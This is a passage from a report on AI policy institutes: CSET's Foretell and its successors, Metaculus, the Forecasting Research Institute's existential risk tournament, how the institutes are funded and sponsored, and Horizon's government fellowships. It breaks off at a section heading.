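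The official could instead trust people who have done well on shorter questions, but their skill may not carry over to longer ones. Forecasters improve through feedback, which comes slowly or never on questions about the distant future, and trends that hold for six months often break within ten years. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says evidence on the accuracy of forecasts more than ten years ahead is especially limited.

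To get round this, Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, proposed that planners describe several possible futures, then write clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show which future was becoming more likely. CSET was the first AI policy institute to try this on a significant scale.

### CSET breaks a large question into small ones

CSET launched a forecasting platform called Foretell in June 2020 (CSET, *Introducing Foretell*, 2020). The software company Cultivate Labs built and maintained the site. By October it had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. The pilot began by asking what technology and security would look like in 2025, and *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET made that question answerable.

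The researchers wrote three scenarios. In one, tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry booms, and the Pentagon and the industry fall out. In another, tensions ease and the industry booms with a global remote workforce. In the last, tensions rise, the economy deteriorates and AI companies come to depend on defence money. The researchers left out the combination of a weak AI industry and falling tensions because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

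Next they listed the trends that would come before each scenario, such as rising tensions with China, and chose things they could count for each trend. For tensions they used four measures:

- trade between the two countries
- US visas for Chinese citizens with extraordinary abilities
- the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China
- Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace

Forecasters saw the past figures for each measure and predicted the next ones. CSET compared their forecast with a projection of the past trend. For trade in 2021, the projection was about $647 billion and the forecast was $505 billion, a gap of $142 billion. CSET divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, the range in which the figure would normally fall if the trend continued. The width was $156 billion, so the result was 0.9. Dividing by the width lets CSET compare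 measures in different units, and gives a gap less weight where past figures varied more.

The other three measures were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for rising tensions was 0.6. The crowd also expected Pentagon spending on AI research to grow a little faster than its trend. Both results were evidence against the scenario in which tensions ease. Spending by AI companies was slight evidence for a boom over a decline.

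Trade with China came to more than $650 billion in 2021, close to the old trend and far above the crowd's forecast. If the crowd had expected no departure from the trend, the tensions score would have been 0.4. But relations got worse, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Trade was therefore a poor measure of tensions in those years, and even a perfect forecast of it would have been misleading about their direction. Scoring can reveal a bad forecast, but choosing and weighting the measures remains a matter of judgement. Page and colleagues acknowledged this and showed, for instance, that giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would have raised the tensions score to 0.8.

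One miss doesn't discredit the method. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* looked at the 16 questions of this kind that had resolved by then, and the early results suggested that the crowd might be able to predict when a figure would depart from its trend. The sample was small, and many questions drew few forecasters. On Foretell, 83 people made 109 forecasts of how much the Pentagon would spend on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020. The answer came in April 2021, almost four months after the period ended, so even a short-term indicator can be slow.

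CSET also tested whether forecasts could help people who disagree about policy. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), it interviewed 17 people from the Pentagon, industry and universities about the future of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Ten expected relations to improve over five years, and seven expected them to stay the same or get worse. The interviewees then forecast 19 measures, as did 382 people on Foretell.

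The two camps differed most clearly on three measures: public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies and the value of their defence contracts. On all three, the crowd sided with the less hopeful group. An optimist who was relying on fast growth in defence contracts would have had reason to reconsider. But nearly half of the optimists also believed that a stronger technology sector would improve relations, and nobody in the other group did. Forecasts of the sector's revenue could not settle that disagreement, because it was about cause and effect.

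### From Maryland to RAND

On 31 January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a programme that the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran with Cultivate Labs. Adam Russell, the laboratory's chief scientist, explained in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) that US government policymakers would now define the questions, and that the answers would feed directly into their guidance and spending decisions. The programme also planned to run sites on classified government networks. Having policymakers define the questions addressed a difficulty that Page had described, which is that forecasts are of little use to officials if the questions don't match how they think about a problem.

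CSET had supported the pilot from its own budget, most of which came from Open Philanthropy. For the Maryland programme, Open Philanthropy gave the laboratory $7,993,780 in seed money over two years to develop two forecasting platforms, with the government as the intended customer.

The platform moved again in February 2024, when RAND took it over with Cultivate Labs. RAND relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The announcement gives no reason for the programme's departure from Maryland (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The timing suggests that money played a part, since a two-year grant from early 2022 would have been running out. Matheny, who had led CSET when it founded Foretell, was by then RAND's president. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $3.4 million over two years to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it into the platform, according to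 Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*.

The method remained in use after both moves. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes it in terms borrowed partly from intelligence analysis. Staff start from a strategic question, list the "drivers" that affect it and choose "signals" that show where each driver is heading. After the crowd forecasts the signals, subject experts help combine the results into a dashboard, an index or a short report for senior officials.

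*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that the platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. It paid 50 forecasters with strong records a monthly fee for ten hours' work, and they consistently beat the rest of the crowd. Six of them also began working directly with RAND's analysts. One research team studying whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. Another team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect the 2025 German elections. Researchers and at least one government client were using the forecasts, though mostly for studies that were still under way, and the overview doesn't name a decision that a forecast changed.

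RAND has since closed the platform. A read-only archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, with 298 of 409 questions scored, but gives no date or reason for the closure. Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grant programme only in early 2024 (Tereick, 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, ended that programme on 30 March 2026 but continued some forecasting grants through its other funds. The two-year gift to RAND would have run out around August. These dates are consistent with the platform closing for lack of funding, but they are the only evidence that it did. If the platform had found a permanent place in government, it would probably have survived one grantmaker's change of mind.

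### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that opened in 2015 and is run by an organisation of the same name. Users give a probability for an event, or a range for a date or quantity, and can revise it as often as they like. The site combines their answers into a community forecast and scores each user when the result is known. Unlike prediction markets such as Polymarket, it doesn't involve betting money. Anyone can read the forecasts for free, so the organisation needs other sources of income.

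Part of Metaculus's funding comes from grants. Open Philanthropy supported it in 2019 and gave it another $5.5 million in 2022 to improve its platform and services, partly so that grantmakers and other institutes could plan better for extreme risks from AI. The rest comes from paid work. When Metaculus advertised for a head of consulting services, it reported growing demand from governments, charities, think tanks and companies, and wanted the new hire to build "a sustainable revenue stream". Consulting makes Metaculus less dependent on grants, but clients who pay for forecasts also choose the questions.

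Open Philanthropy, an early client, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. A grantmaker deciding in 2020 whose view of AI to trust would have had far fewer scored questions to judge by.

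Metaculus has also worked with RAND on how to make forecasts useful to planners. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, extends the procedure CSET used. Planners write scenarios, derive signals from them, and keep the questions whose answers would be most informative. They revisit the scenarios whenever a forecast changes or an event contradicts one of their assumptions. The last step is a briefing timed to fit the client's planning cycle, because a forecast that arrives after the budget has passed won't change it. Metaculus's Sylvain Chevalier also describes the difficulty of using forecasts in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, writing that newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast".

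Human forecasters are also slow and expensive, and Metaculus has been testing whether AI systems could do some of the work. In its contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four quarters, though the gap in one quarter was small enough to be due to chance. The professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems on its leaderboard when *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed the evidence.

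### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the long-term chances of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on these dangers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the groups as having different claims to knowledge about the future, because the superforecasters had a record of accuracy on short-term questions and the experts knew the subjects.

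The institute could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so it gave participants credit for accurate answers to the short-term questions and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. At the end they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. If superforecasters and experts disagreed only because each group lacked the other's information, months of argument should have brought their forecasts closer.

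AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Other things equal, a government that accepted the experts' figure would have reason to spend about eight times as much on prevention as one that accepted the superforecasters'. The Brier score would not help a government choose between the two forecasts, because no one could calculate it after extinction, and if humanity survived, both scores would be close to zero (0.0009 for the 3 percent forecast and 0.00001 for the 0.38 percent forecast).

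In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Because participants were chosen for their opposing views, these figures don't show how common either view is. The institute asked both groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most, which is close to what CSET had tried to do for US–China relations.

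The tournament also asked about nearer events, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, to the AI results that occurred. These were scores on three standard tests for language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold level by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

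Participants made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts reflect what informed people believed then and are a poor guide to what to expect now. They are useful mainly as evidence about the forecasters. The AI experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, which is some reason to give more weight to what they said about AI. But there are only four results, and they are not independent tests because all four depended on the same advances in language models. Accuracy about the speed of progress also does not establish accuracy about extinction, which depends on what people do with the systems and whether safeguards work.

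Nearly all the errors were also in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts could not remove them. Superforecasters had learned from hundreds of political questions that dramatic change is rare and that the recent past is a good starting point. In AI, the recent past was a poor guide because progress was speeding up. This is probably why their approach worked less well here than in the IARPA contest, although no one can tell from the scores alone what each person was thinking.

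Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says the tournament helped to inspire a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Participants had predicted that AI systems would soon do so well on most existing tests that the tests would stop being informative, and their views on AI risk did not depend much on the scores. This was useful to a funder deciding which tests to pay for, even though the participants had underestimated how quickly the scores would rise.

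Rosenberg was replying to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. The essay estimates that donors linked to effective altruism have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and argues that this much money should have produced clear cases of better decisions, just as work on other causes has led to lives saved or laws passed. The writer's main theory is that donors still fund forecasting because it has become part of the movement's culture.

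In *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"* (2026), Rosenberg responds that his institute has influenced safety policies at frontier AI companies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. He also argues that the institute should be compared with think tanks such as GovAI and IAPS, whose effects are just as hard to measure. This is a reasonable point about the standard of proof, though it could equally be a reason to ask the think tanks for more evidence. He largely agrees with the critics about accuracy. He has been "underwhelmed" by both experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress, and his institute is now trying to identify the people who forecast it best.

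## 2018 to 2026: small independent institutes and what they cost

IAPS, one of the think tanks Rosenberg named, began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, a research charity only a few years older. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 because they thought too few organisations compared different ways of doing good. At first they were its only researchers. Rethink Priorities says it grew to more than 60 staff under their joint leadership. Much of its work was on subjects far from AI, such as global health and the welfare of farmed shrimp.

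### How a research charity became a host

Rethink Priorities needed payroll, hiring and visa support for its own staff, and its Special Projects programme shared that support with the outside groups it sponsored. Davis (2025) gave figures for a year of this work in a fundraising post. Eight sponsored projects, and one that only bought services, expected to spend a total of $7.7 million in 2025. Supporting them took the equivalent of four full-time staff and cost $650,000, about 8 percent of that amount. These staff hired 22 employees and 10 contractors for the projects and obtained six British and American visas. Forty groups asked about sponsorship that year.

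At the usual minimum fee of 14 percent, spending of $7.7 million would bring in almost $1.1 million. Rethink Priorities also paid for some of the support from its central operations budget, so the true cost was more than $650,000 and the margin was smaller than the difference between the two figures. The saving for the projects is clearer, because eight small organisations shared four administrators when each might otherwise have needed at least one.

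The projects' directors valued speed most. Owain Evans runs Truthful AI, which studies deception in language models. He moved it from another sponsor to Rethink Priorities and said the arrangement let him hire quickly and keep his visa. The directors of the Centre for AI Security and Access said they could soon accept tax-exempt grants and hire a research assistant. Rethink Priorities chose these comments for an appeal to donors, so they don't show how often sponsorship goes badly.

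Hosting another institute does little for the host's own finances, since Rethink Priorities has to use grants to IAPS for IAPS's work. Davis wrote that his main institutional funders typically do not give unrestricted money, and he was asking donors for $250,000 to strengthen departments such as finance and human resources. A hosted institute can also have a larger budget than its host. Rethink Priorities planned a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, excluding IAPS and the sponsored projects, while IAPS alone expected to spend about $10 million.

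### From a team to a separate charity

Rethink Priorities already had an AI governance and strategy team when it launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023. IAPS had its own mission, to reduce the risks of frontier AI through policy research and by training and connecting people in the field. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* promised both long research projects and quick briefings for officials with urgent questions.

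After the launch, IAPS still answered to Rethink Priorities' board and relied on its operations department. But it now had its own name, director and research agenda, which funders could support separately. The separate name probably also helped in Washington, because Rethink Priorities was known for its work on shrimp, and congressional aides might not have looked there for advice on chip exports.

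Leaving the fiscal sponsor takes more work. The project's leaders have to incorporate a new organisation, appoint a board and apply to the IRS for tax-exempt status. The sponsor then transfers the remaining grant money, and the staff sign new contracts. Staff on work visas need the new employer to sponsor their visas, which is one reason IAPS planned legal entities in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

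IAPS began recruiting its first dedicated finance specialist in January 2026, at a salary of $105,000 to $115,000. IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026) lists duties including choosing accounting software, setting up accounts for both entities, tracking the restrictions on each grant and preparing for audits. Rethink Priorities had been doing this work, and its finance team was to help with the handover. Davis described the coming separation as one of the extra demands on his own operations staff.

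IAPS planned to leave its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in the summer of 2026. The January advertisement described IAPS as a project of Rethink Priorities, but IAPS's August advertisement, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* (2026), did not mention the sponsor. This is consistent with a completed separation, but IAPS may just have shortened the text.

Epoch AI, which had never been a department of Rethink Priorities, became independent earlier. Jaime Sevilla and a loose group of collaborators had been compiling data on important machine learning systems, and early in 2022 they published a study showing that the computing power used to train such systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. They set up Epoch AI that year to continue the work, with Rethink Priorities as sponsor. It is now an independent US nonprofit, and Davis did not include it among the sponsored projects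 he described in 2025. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $4,132,488 over two years for Epoch AI's general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*.

Think tanks also spin out teams they built themselves. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which advises European institutions on technology, decided to turn its advanced AI programme into an independent foundation called Arq, led by the programme's head, Max Reddel. CFG's *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* explains that its board thought such a fast-moving field needed its own institution. Rethink Priorities, which had let one AI team go, planned to hire another in 2026 to look for gaps in the field. The new team might also help to launch projects to fill them.

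### What one renewal means for fifty people

The published grants to IAPS show how fast it grew and how much of the money came from one place.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,916,898 | Salaries and operating costs |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $11,510,081 over two years | General support |
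| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $272,000, plus a pledge of $300,000 in matching funds | General support |

Open Philanthropy's January and April 2024 grants both included researcher development. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records the much larger grant that followed a year later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made its grant to Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2026). Open Philanthropy supplied about 96 percent of the total in the table, even if IAPS received the full matching pledge. IAPS also has individual donors, so Open Philanthropy's share of its whole income is lower.

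The 2025 grant averages $5.8 million a year, about 58 percent of the $10 million that IAPS expected to spend in 2026. IAPS expected to have about 50 staff by the end of that year, or $200,000 of spending per person, so the grant pays for about 29 posts. If the two-year grant began in April 2025, it ends in the spring of 2027. Without a renewal or replacement, IAPS would then be short of about $480,000 a month, which a reserve of $2 million would cover for roughly four months. The 2025 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including the matching pledge, would cover three weeks of the institute's total spending.

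Rethink Priorities tries to keep at least 12 months of spending in reserve for each of its research areas, because its funders usually decide once a year. IAPS would need to hold about $10 million to follow the same rule, nearly as much as its largest grant. Few funders want to pay for a reserve that large when the money could fund research.

IAPS added 10 staff in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), and in August 2026 it was advertising for two to five more people to run special projects, in permanent posts paying up to $165,000. It had also taken a 45-seat office in Washington and wanted to expand its programmes team from four people to about ten by the end of the year. The only large grant in the table would run out about six months after a new employee started in October. IAPS may well have had further commitments that it had not announced, since a budget of $10 million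 already required about $4 million a year from other sources. It does not accept money from companies, so foundations and individual donors would have to make up any loss.

A large funder can soften the end of its support with a final grant and plenty of notice, but dependence on that funder affects decisions long before then. A director who isn't sure of funding for the next two years will find it difficult to promise a researcher time for a three-year project, or to persuade a senior official to leave a secure job.

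### GovAI's accounts as a worked example

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. It began the year with about 30 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and ended it with 40. It also hosted 81 fellows for three months each, though its director gives the number as 74. If staff numbers rose steadily, they averaged about 35. The fellows add about 20 person-years, for a total of 55, so GovAI spent about $215,000 per person-year.

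| Type of spending | Approximate share | Amount | Per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including fellows | 60% | $7.1 million | $129,000 |
| Premises and equipment | 20% | $2.4 million | $43,000 |
| Other operations, such as lawyers, contractors, events and travel | 20% | $2.4 million | $43,000 |
| Total | 100% | $11.9 million | $215,000 |

This is a rough figure. The cost per person-year could be as low as $198,000 if most of the new staff joined early in the year, or as high as $237,000 if most joined late. Using 74 fellows instead of 81 adds about $7,000. The total also includes the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. GovAI doesn't publish that cost separately, but if it took a quarter of the premises budget, the running cost per person-year would be about $205,000.

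A more serious weakness is that the average treats fellows the same as senior researchers. Fellows are still learning the subject, and staff spend time supervising them, so a funder can't expect 55 person-years of finished research. Leaving the fellows out would be worse, because the resulting cost of $340,000 per member of staff would include stipends and desks for 81 other people.

Rethink Priorities asked for $270,000 to employ two researchers on its new AI team for a year, or $135,000 each. That excludes central operations, which accounted for a third of its expected spending in 2025. Adding a proportionate share gives a rough figure of $200,000 per researcher, close to the figures for GovAI and IAPS. A ten-person institute on similar terms would need about $2 million a year.

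Part of GovAI's spending goes on running itself as an independent organisation. When it left Oxford in 2021, it became a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its first full year as an independent organisation was 2025. That year it completed its first audit, set up its own financial operations and named 11 recruits to its operations team, including a general counsel, two hiring specialists and an office manager. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 over the same year.

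Leaving a sponsor was not the only reason for those recruits. GovAI was also moving its main UK office from Oxford to London, running more fellowships and preparing to grow, and it says the larger operations team will let it add up to 30 more staff over the coming years. Still, Special Projects supported eight organisations with four people, which suggests that a small institute gives up a lot when it leaves a host. In return, its leaders answer to their own board. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner of CSET, the China specialist Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who all know its work from the inside. However, a board drawn from the same small field may be slow to notice that field's shared mistakes.

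GovAI expected six more staff in January 2026 and about 100 fellows over the year. At $215,000 per person-year, that implies a budget of about $15 million, excluding a new office in Washington. Its income looks less concentrated than IAPS's, since it lists many small donors as well as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two general support grants to GovAI totalling $2,995,207, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*. That equals a quarter of the year's spending, but Open Philanthropy had also made a grant the previous November, so its share may have been much larger.

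### When a funder collapses

For most of 2022, groups working on AI risk had a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues. Within months it had committed well over $100 million, much of it to research on AI and pandemics. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

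Grantees lost the money they had been promised and risked having to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets those who manage a failed company's estate try to recover money that the company gave away in the two years before it failed. The Future Fund had existed for nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. Suppose it had promised an institute $1 million and paid half. The institute would lose the unpaid $500,000 at once, and a cautious director would set aside the $500,000 already in the bank in case it had to be returned. The institute would then have staff hired for a $1 million programme and no grant money it could safely spend.

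Because a sponsor usually owns its projects' funds, a claim against it can put every project at risk, including those that had no part in the events behind the claim. In December 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. GovAI was one of its projects at the time. Effective Ventures then began turning its projects into separate organisations or finding other organisations to host them, and GovAI became independent during that process.

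Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply for funding, but it also paused most new grants in the area while it decided how selective to be. The invitation probably saved some projects, but it also made the field more dependent on a single grantmaker than it had been a month earlier. A director who had found two major funders could now be back to one.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

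The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in Washington in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong laws on AI safety. In 2024 it published a model bill under which a new federal agency would license the most dangerous AI systems. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that the usual donors had declined to fund it and that it would have to shut within about a month unless others stepped in. It ran out of money and closed later that year.

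In CAIP's last months, Green-Lowe argued that donors were spending their money on the wrong things. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He reasoned that an organisation should put most of its people on its central task, which was to change the incentives of AI companies, because they profit from releasing powerful systems quickly and bear little of the risk. In his view, people already understood those incentives well enough but lacked the political strength to change them, which more papers would not supply. He also complained of "orphaned" policies, sensible proposals that a researcher had published but that nobody was turning into bills or pressing on Congress.

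Research organisations partly agree with him. One of the lessons Davis listed from 2025 was that even rigorous research has little influence without outreach and the right partners. Ash Carter's part in drafting the 1991 law on Soviet warheads is consistent with this.

His ratio is uncertain because it depends on who counts as a researcher. IAPS calls itself a research organisation, but its staff also brief congressional offices, appear in the press and say their work has shaped two bills. CAIP's staff had to study policy before they could draft a bill. Sorting people by how they spend their time instead of by job title might reveal many more part-time advocates.

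Tax law also explains some of the imbalance. A separate charity with IAPS's budget of $10 million could spend up to $650,000 a year on lobbying under the expenditure test. At GovAI's cost per person-year, that would pay for three of an institute's fifty staff. Donors who want to fund much more lobbying have to support a 501(c)(4) group. But the limit does not cover everything Green-Lowe wanted, since briefing senators' staff on AI risks does not count as lobbying if the institute takes no position on a bill.

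Open Philanthropy's old worry about harm also bears on the argument. A paper that recommends a bad policy may do little damage if nobody reads it, but a successful campaign puts the policy into law, so a funder that doubts whether a particular bill would help has reason to pay for research first. Green-Lowe would answer that waiting can also do harm, because companies continue to build more powerful systems while researchers refine their proposals. A ratio of three researchers to one advocate is hard to defend if researchers have already identified a few measures that would help under most circumstances, such as requiring companies to test their most powerful systems, but it may be about right if they still disagree about the likely effects of those measures.

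CAIP's failure to raise money doesn't settle this. Other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, were pressing Congress on AI in the same period, so donors were still funding some advocacy. They may have doubted CAIP's strategy, its bill or its chances of success. Grantmakers seldom publish their reasons for turning a group down, so the main public record is the applicant's account. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in concluding that advocates deserved more money, though he was also better placed than most to know how few people were doing the work.

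### Institutes with other backers or aims

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity funded by its own large endowment, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 with £5 million over five years. The institute studies how data and AI affect people and society, including the public's views on technologies such as facial recognition. Nuffield's backing means it has had less need than IAPS to persuade an outside grantmaker every two years. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, and it treats AI largely as a question of corporate power. Its *Policy Brief* collection covers subjects including labour, competition, surveillance and climate. Katie Wells, a senior fellow there, testified in June 2026 to a congressional subcommittee on the protection of workers, and a colleague has testified to Philadelphia's city council.

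Two Washington groups are more concerned that America will build too little. The Institute for Progress, which Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp started in 2022, wants faster scientific and industrial progress and works on subjects such as research funding and skilled immigration. Open Philanthropy has supported it as well, though its agenda differs from those of other groups with the same funder. The Foundation for American Innovation, called the Lincoln Network until 2023, brings together technologists and the political right, but it has also published work by GovAI's Sam Manning proposing ways for the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on jobs.

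## 2019 to 2026: advising governments and placing staff in them

Officials may not read the proposals that institutes publish, so most institutes also advise them directly by briefing them, answering government consultations and sometimes writing drafts for them. Some institutes lend their own staff to governments, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people to work full time in government offices.

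### The routes into government

The quickest way for a think tank to advise a government is a briefing, in which a researcher explains a subject to officials or their aides, usually in private, or testifies at a public hearing. Governments also hold consultations, in which they invite written comments from anyone interested. The White House held one in 2025 before it published its AI Action Plan, and IAPS says the plan's provisions on research priorities and on verifying the location of AI chips reflect its recommendations. But the White House received more than 10,000 comments, and others may have recommended the same things.

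Officials who lack time or expertise may ask an institute to draft part of a rule. They may also appoint one of its staff to an official body, such as the commission on AI where Jason Matheny served while he ran CSET. In a secondment, the institute lends a staff member to a government department but keeps them on its own payroll. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. A fellow whom an outside charity pays to work in government does much the same work as regular staff there, and usually hopes to stay afterwards.

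| Route | What the government gets | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing or testimony | An explanation and answers to questions | Testimony, but not private briefings |
| Consultation response | Written recommendations | The response and the final policy |
| Drafting | Text for a rule or bill | The final text, but seldom the earlier drafts |
| Seat on an official body | An expert who helps to write its conclusions | The members and their report, but not who wrote which part |
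| Secondment | An experienced person on loan | The post, but little of the daily work |
| Fellow paid by a charity | A full-time specialist at little or no cost | The placement, but little of the daily work |

### How Horizon selects, pays and places fellows

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, was recruiting for CSET in 2019 and met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that hiring them was risky and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship for technical people, housed it while Zwetsloot had no charity of his own, and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent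 $2.66 million in its first year.

Congress still has few AI specialists. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Most technical knowledge in Congress comes from committee staff. Aides in members' own offices cover AI along with several other subjects, so a fellow placed in one of these offices may know more about AI than anyone else there.

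Applicants for Horizon's 2027 class had to answer written questions, sit interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They did not need experience in policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out what follows for those who succeed:

- From January to March they train part time and remotely, while keeping their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, then meet policy experts at a weekend in Washington.
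- In April and May they choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whether to take a fellow. Horizon says nearly everyone finds a place.
- They start full-time work, usually in the summer, for six months as junior fellows or a year otherwise, and may be able to renew for a second term.

Junior fellows earn $78,000 a year. They typically have less than three years' experience and can work only at think tanks. Fellows earn $130,000, and senior fellows, a level Horizon added for 2027, earn at least $190,000. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A fellow on $130,000 therefore costs Horizon up to $153,000 a year before its own overheads.

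Most fellows had a basic salary of $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon kept pay low enough not to attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. That risk is greater with senior fellows, whose pay is close to the ceiling of the ordinary federal pay scale, although someone with 12 years' experience in the technology industry may still be taking a large pay cut to become one. Horizon says more than 90 percent of former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Some would presumably have found such jobs without Horizon, since it selects applicants who want a career in public service.

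### Who directs a fellow, and which ethics rules apply

The host office supervises fellows and decides what they work on. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to advance particular policies. But it chooses who enters the pool and what they learn before they start. A donor can therefore have some influence without instructing fellows, if the selection favours people who already share the donor's concerns.

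The Senate, the House and executive agencies have different ethics rules for these placements. Senate fellows who work full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the code of conduct for Senate staff, and their supervisors must report who pays them and how much. House offices may host fellows from educational programmes, but under House ethics guidance they should not assign fellows work that benefits the sponsoring organisation, except through what the fellow learns. Executive agencies can borrow staff from nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the nonprofit may continue to pay them. While at an agency, borrowed staff are subject to the same main federal conflict-of-interest laws as civil servants.

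Those laws mainly cover financial interests. For instance, officials may not work on a particular matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. A Horizon fellow who studies chip exports at the Commerce Department would not normally break this rule, because Horizon earns nothing from the result. Horizon's donors may care a great deal about the result, but the law doesn't treat that as a conflict. The House guidance is closer to what critics worry about, but it is unclear whether a policy that a donor favours counts as a benefit to the sponsor.

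A fellowship can add its own rules. The Health Policy Fellows programme, which also places people in Congress and the executive branch, requires them to give up board seats and stop work on research grants before their placements begin.

### Politico's October 2023 investigation

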